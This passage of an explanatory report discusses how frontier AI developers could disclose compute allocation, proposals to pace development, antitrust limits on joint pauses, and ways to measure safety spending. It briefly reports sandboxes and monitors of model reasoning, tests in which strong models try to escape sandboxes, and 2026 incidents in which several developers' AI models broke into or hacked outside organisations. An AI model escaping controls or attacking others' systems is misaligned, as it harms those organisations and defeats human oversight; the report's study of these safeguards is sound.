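The developer then converts all the chip hours into one unit, because a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one. The conversion rates affect how large research's share appears. Suppose a company uses 100,000 old chips for customers and 50,000 new ones for research. If one new chip counts as two old ones, research takes 50% of the total, and if it counts as three, research takes 60%. Dean and Larsen would therefore have developers publish their conversion rates.

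Next, software and staff sort the jobs. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen give this invented example of what the resulting disclosure could look like.

| Use of computing capacity | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Customer requests that feed into training | 2% |
| Other customer requests | 19% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% |
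| Research that does not raise capability | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

The first two rows total 66%. In a second example, a company that is pacing cuts capability work to 20% and gives 51% of its capacity to customers. It would publish such figures, for example every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Rivals could then learn of a change within weeks instead of waiting for the next model.

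The disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the research that supposedly does not raise capability. Projects that use more computing capacity would be more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing capacity for this research went to disguised capability work, the chance that the sample would include at least one such project is about 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). If a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the project as capability work from a description written by the developer.

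Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a determined cheat. They worry most about two loopholes, partly because a company could use them without lying outright. One is computing capacity outside the company's own records. A developer might, for example, pay a partner to run experiments on the partner's chips. This is hard to rule out in an industry where developers rent most of their hardware, sometimes from each other. Dean and Larsen want each company to state explicitly that it isn't doing this.

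The other loophole is to classify capability work as something else. A team under pressure to meet a target may persuade itself that its project is about reliability. The broad definition of capability work makes this harder than Anthropic's 14-day rule does, because that rule exempts safety research. But under the broad definition, alignment work that also improves the product has to compete with capability research for the same limited allowance.

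Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could keep the error around 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing capacity, a developer that reports using 20% for capability work might be using 26%, which is still far less than a developer using 66%.

However, a fixed share would not slow progress for long. If capacity grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, then after about ten months 20% of it will equal 66% of the original capacity. Developers would then do as much capability research as before, unless they kept lowering the share.

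### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal for slowing development, but only Anthropic's relied on binding government rules. Mathur lists Amodei's five principles for a law: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on using AI to build its successors, and measures to control the pace of development. If regulators found a model's risk unacceptable, they could block its training, internal use or commercial release. These powers would cover models that a developer keeps for its own research, which rules on public launches would not.

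Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and that a company demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarises the argument that common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground. Despite the pause, OpenAI's place on the Intelligence Index had not suffered by mid-November.

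OpenAI suggested measuring the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations, so lower is better. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures even though they are commercially sensitive.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Reasoning has driven much of the progress since 2024, so a developer could stay below a perplexity threshold and still improve its models considerably. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from internal code. Altman and Brockman did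 not say where the first threshold should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

Amodei's version would bind a company that refused to cooperate, but its effect would depend on the quality of the regulator. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He has the same doubt about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if they tried to game it.

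### Whom the rules would protect

Some critics think companies such as Anthropic want regulation because it would keep competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Anthropic's founders sincerely believed their warnings.

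A rule can protect established companies even if its supporters sincerely intend something else. Suppose mandatory tests cost each developer $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue run rate in the third quarter of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million a year. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but such an exemption would help a small company only until it came close to the frontier.

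The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* charges more specifically that Amodei's safety rules would restrict open-weight models. It compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. The power to block models that fail safety tests would probably affect open-weight developers most, because they can't add safeguards to copies that others have downloaded. This difference in risk is real, so even a fair test could produce an outcome that suits Anthropic.

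Such rules could also make the leading companies hurry more, unless the rules also controlled how fast those companies moved. With fewer cheap alternatives, the leaders would keep more of the market, and in Choi and colleagues' model, a larger share for the first firm makes early launches more attractive.

### When competitors may agree to wait

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that the law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. Amodei similarly wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

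The legal risk of a joint agreement depends largely on how a court classifies it. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Department of Justice and the FTC could publish guidance placing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

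That would help developers share a method for detecting dangerous requests, but a joint delay is harder to defend. In a comment to the two agencies, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argued that collaboration between competitors is often beneficial and that the central question is whether it is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. An agreement to hold back better models for three months would do both, at least during that time. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging cheap, inferior work.

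Each developer could reduce the antitrust risk by announcing its own policy and responding to what the others do, instead of making a joint agreement. Regular disclosure of computing use would make this easier, although competitors that exchange sensitive business information can also attract antitrust scrutiny. A law requiring every developer to wait would be legally safer, because the companies would be following an order instead of making a deal.

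### Duties that already apply to everyone

Some common rules already exist. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets these requirements. Anthropic has a compliance document for SB 53 alongside its voluntary policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real".

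Unlike the clauses on rivals, these duties don't lapse when a competitor is careless. But developers still choose many of their own safeguards. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The future of state laws is also uncertain. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to block state regulation of AI, while Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

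Congress is considering broader rules. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that covers models used internally as well as public ones. Developers would have to publish how they use risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model internally, send the Department of Commerce regular confidential reports on the risks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These requirements would not limit how often a developer launches new models.

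## What developers spend on safety

If short leads make developers less careful, safety should get a smaller share of their staff and computing capacity as rivals draw closer. Outsiders can't check this, because no frontier developer publishes an audited figure for safety spending. Anthropic's prospectus has the most detailed accounts, but they don't list safety costs separately. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. The computing figure combines training models, serving customers and testing for dangerous behaviour. Accounting rules don't require a separate line for safety, and a company that wanted to add one would first have to decide which costs to include.

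### What counts as safety

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes a wide range of precautions. OpenAI trains its frontier models in sandboxes, closed environments without live internet access. Monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's reasoning and actions, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models also try to break out of the sandboxes, and these tests use chips that could have done other work.

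Some of these precautions would make sense even for a company that cared only about profit. A sandbox that stops an AI agent from attacking another company also stops it from damaging OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic's security work serves the same two purposes. According to Mathur, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

A developer's estimated safety spending can change by a factor of several depending on which categories are counted. The following figures are for an invented developer with an annual budget of $10 billion.

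| Category | Cost | Running total as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $300 million | 3% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $100 million | 4% |
| Filters against misuse | $400 million | 8% |
| Security | $500 million | 13% |
| Revenue lost through delays and restrictions | $700 million | 20% |

This developer could truthfully claim to spend 3% or 13% on safety. The forgone revenue in the last row may be the largest sacrifice a developer makes, but it isn't spending and doesn't appear in the company's accounts as a cost. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and he called the recent delays costly, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. To measure this sacrifice, someone would have to estimate what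 Anthropic would have earned if it had been less careful.

Without agreed categories, a company can describe its safety effort in terms nobody can dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI. He counted informing the public about the risks and arguing for regulation, as well as research, as part of that fraction.

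### Counting the staff

In March 2026, the London business intelligence firm Glass.ai counted 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column republished by Mint. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up at most about 3.4% of the total. The companies had declined to give the columnist their own figures.

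Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It defined such work broadly, from alignment and security to preventing chatbots from worsening users' mental health. The search missed some people who don't describe their work online. It may also have counted some who aren't really employees, since it considered safety fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report security flaws for rewards, known as bug bounties.

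OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but gave no figures of their own. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose main job is reducing risks from advanced AI. This objection is reasonable. If five engineers each spend a fifth of their time making a model harder to misuse, they do the work of one full-time safety employee, but a count of full-time safety staff would include none of them. But even if Glass.ai missed two out of every three safety workers, the true share would be only about 10%.

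Headcount is also a poor measure of influence. Mint's columnist noted that one person was the main author of Claude's constitution, the 84-page document on how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The columnist took this as a sign of low investment, but it could equally mean that a few people can have a large effect.

Staff counts are also becoming less informative as AI agents do more of the research. OpenAI reported in September that its agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). A safety team's share of the work matches its share of the staff only if its researchers use agents as much as everyone else does. If 5 of a company's 100 researchers work on safety, and each gets one agent-workday per day while everyone else gets 3.1, safety has 5% of the staff but only about 2.5% of the combined human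 and agent labour.

### Percentages of computing capacity

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing capacity it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development by AI systems took about 12%. The two categories could overlap, since AI systems can do safety research too.

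One week may not be typical. If a company uses 6 of its 100 research chips for safety and then starts a large training run on 50 extra chips, the safety share falls to 4%, even though the safety team has as many chips as before. The figure also leaves out the chips that serve customers. If those are half of the total, 6% of research computing is 3% of all computing. The filters that check customers' questions probably run on those chips, in which case the 6% doesn't include them.

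OpenAI has said that it moved 5–10% of compute to safety. This figure is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 6% because it measures the increase in safety's share, not the total share. If safety already had 2% of OpenAI's compute, it would have 7–12% after the move, and if it already had 8%, it would have 13–18%. The two companies may also define safety differently. OpenAI could therefore be devoting several times as large a share to safety as Anthropic does, or a similar share.

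*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring required about 20% more computing. If a job that took 100 chip-hours now takes 120, monitoring accounts for 17% of the new total. That share applies only to monitored jobs. If those jobs made up a quarter of OpenAI's computing before the change, monitoring would take slightly less than 5% of the company's new total. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, so monitoring's share of OpenAI's total computing may have risen since August even if the overhead per job stayed the same.

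### The 20% pledge

OpenAI had once promised much more. In 2023, it set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised to use 20% of its computing power for safety research, according to Mint's columnist. Within a year, OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

The company does not appear to have published how much computing capacity the team received, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short. A percentage alone would not have settled this, because it could refer to the company's capacity on the day of the promise or to its current capacity. If capacity grows fourfold a year, 20% of the original capacity equals 5% of current capacity after one year and 1.25% after two. Keeping the team at 20% of current capacity would mean giving it four times as much computing capacity each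 year. A developer that finds this too expensive can use the original capacity as the base and still describe the pledge as 20%.

### Counting publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measured developers' safety effort by what they publish. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that each was about safety. The author then used a regression to estimate how each company's share of safety publications had changed up to the end of 2025. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

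The author suggests that Anthropic's safety research may not have declined, because the company may just have published more about products such as Claude Code. The comparison between companies is even less reliable. A paper in an index is a much smaller event than a post on a company's front page, so the author advises discounting the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so one more safety post in a typical year would change that year's safety share by about 17 percentage points.

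Secrecy can also distort the count. Suppose a developer produces 20 safety papers and 80 capability papers a year. If it stops publishing half of its capability papers to keep them from rivals, safety's share of its publications rises from 20% to 33%, even though its research hasn't changed. Developers have become more secretive about methods that rivals could copy, so a rising safety share could reflect stronger competition. Secrecy can lower the share too, because a developer may withhold safety research that describes how to get around a safeguard.

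### Anthropic moves its engineers

The clearest evidence of a change in priorities is Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026. According to Mathur, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical team leaders. Most of the first group came from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models efficiently). Anthropic did not say exactly when that group moved.

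Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz, so the 100 people are about 2% of the company. The move would nearly double the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted in March, but the proportional increase is smaller if Anthropic is right that the count was far too low.

The company could easily afford to move the engineers. If 100 engineers each cost it $1 million a year, the total is about half a day's revenue at the third quarter's rate. The main sacrifice is the work they would otherwise have done on new models. Moving engineers is better evidence of a company's priorities than hiring, because a company can hire for safety without taking anyone away from its products. It isn't clear how long the engineers will stay in their new jobs, or whether some will go back when pre-training starts in January.

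The moves followed a series of incidents, several of which appear in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the start-up Hugging Face. On 30 July, after a review of 141,000 test runs, Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta made a similar disclosure on 5 August, as did Google on 18 September.

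Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic to delay its next model. He wrote in his September essay that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, which is another possible reason. If that is why he moved the engineers, he might have done so even without the summer's break-ins. But the incidents gave him reason to doubt that existing safeguards could keep up with faster progress, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

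### Ahead, behind or after an incident

The next table lists the dated decisions and estimates with each company's position at the time. The positions come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, except the last, which is from the Intelligence Index.

| Date | Decision or estimate | Position | Recent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI promises 20% to safety research | First, with no close rival | None comparable |
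| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the team | First, with Anthropic close behind | None comparable |
| 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic gives safety 6% of research computing | Less than a point ahead of OpenAI | Hugging Face attack just before, not yet traced to OpenAI |
| August 2026 | OpenAI adds monitoring with a 20% overhead | Less than a point behind Anthropic | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face |
| By 30 November 2026 | Anthropic moves over 100 engineers | First in mid-November | Break-ins by four developers' models |

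The first two rows fit the view that short leads leave no slack for safety. OpenAI made its most generous promise when it was far ahead, and dissolved the team after rivals caught up. But the team lost both its leaders at about the same time, and a company can dissolve a team over a dispute or in a reorganisation, not just to save resources.

In 2026, incidents seem to explain changes in safety investment better than a developer's position in the race does. OpenAI added monitoring when it was slightly behind, and Anthropic moved engineers when it was ahead, but both acted after their models had broken into other organisations. OpenAI says its stronger safeguards date from the Hugging Face incident. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who left OpenAI's safety team in the autumn, argued that the company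 fixes problems only when they emerge.

An incident doesn't always have the same effect, though. Constantin reported that in August, less than three weeks after disclosing its own break-ins, Anthropic saw no need to pause training. By late November, it had delayed pre-training and moved its engineers. In the meantime, it had released several models and raised $81 billion from its public offering, which made it easier to be cautious.

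Companies have more reason to announce safety spending after an incident, because they need to reassure customers and regulators. A developer that doubled its safety budget in a year without incidents might never mention it. Incidents could therefore appear to cause spending that had begun earlier.

These data are too few to show a trend. That would require measuring the same thing at the same company on at least two dates, and the public has only one week of Anthropic's computing and one count of safety staff. Anthropic's July estimate predates its disclosure of the break-ins, so an estimate for a week in December would show whether its priorities had changed. The only long series is the count of publications. In 2025, when OpenAI led the index for most of the year, the share of its publications about safety rose while Anthropic's fell. This fits the idea that leaders can afford more safety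 work, but Anthropic's growing number of product posts would explain its fall equally well.

### More money can be a smaller share

A developer can increase its safety spending every year and still give safety a lower priority. Anthropic's expenses for computing and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If safety had taken 8% of this in the first period and 4% in the second, its budget would have grown from $186 million to $358 million. Anthropic could then accurately say that it had nearly doubled its spending on safety, even though safety's share had halved.

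The kind of safety work determines whether the amount spent or its share of total spending matters. A research team that wants to understand why models deceive people needs a certain number of experiments, and more money buys more of them regardless of what the rest of the company spends. But a developer that runs four times as many agents needs about four times as much monitoring to watch each of them as closely as before, so a constant monitoring budget would mean weaker supervision.

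The share of a company's budget that goes to safety is a better measure of how competition affects its choices than the absolute amount, because nearly every budget in the industry is growing. Safety spending could rise during a period of close competition even if competition had reduced safety's share of the budget.

### What developers would have to publish

To answer the question, developers would have to report the same few quantities every quarter. The most important are the staff time and computing capacity used for alignment research, capability tests, security, and filters against misuse. Each figure should come with the company's total, so that readers can calculate shares as well as absolute growth. Developers would also have to publish figures for past quarters, because otherwise the series would begin after the incidents of 2026, with no earlier figures for comparison.

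Dean and Larsen's proposal for disclosing the use of computing capacity would supply part of this information. But their definition of capability work is broad enough to include alignment research that also improves the product, which would hide cuts to that research. Developers could avoid this by reporting work with both effects in a separate category.

Someone outside the company would have to check the numbers. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey's sample was too small and its questions were not detailed enough. Similar problems could affect Anthropic's estimate of 6%. An auditor would need to see how Anthropic sorted its jobs and whether the week in July was typical.

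Developers could still only estimate the revenue they lose to caution, but they could publish the facts behind the estimate, such as each model's planned and actual launch dates. If four developers reported every quarter for two years, they would produce 32 observations. The lead would change about seven times in that period at the rate since early 2024. Researchers could use this small sample to compare what each developer spends on safety when a rival is close and when it has a comfortable lead, and to check whether incidents explain more of the difference than the size of the lead does.
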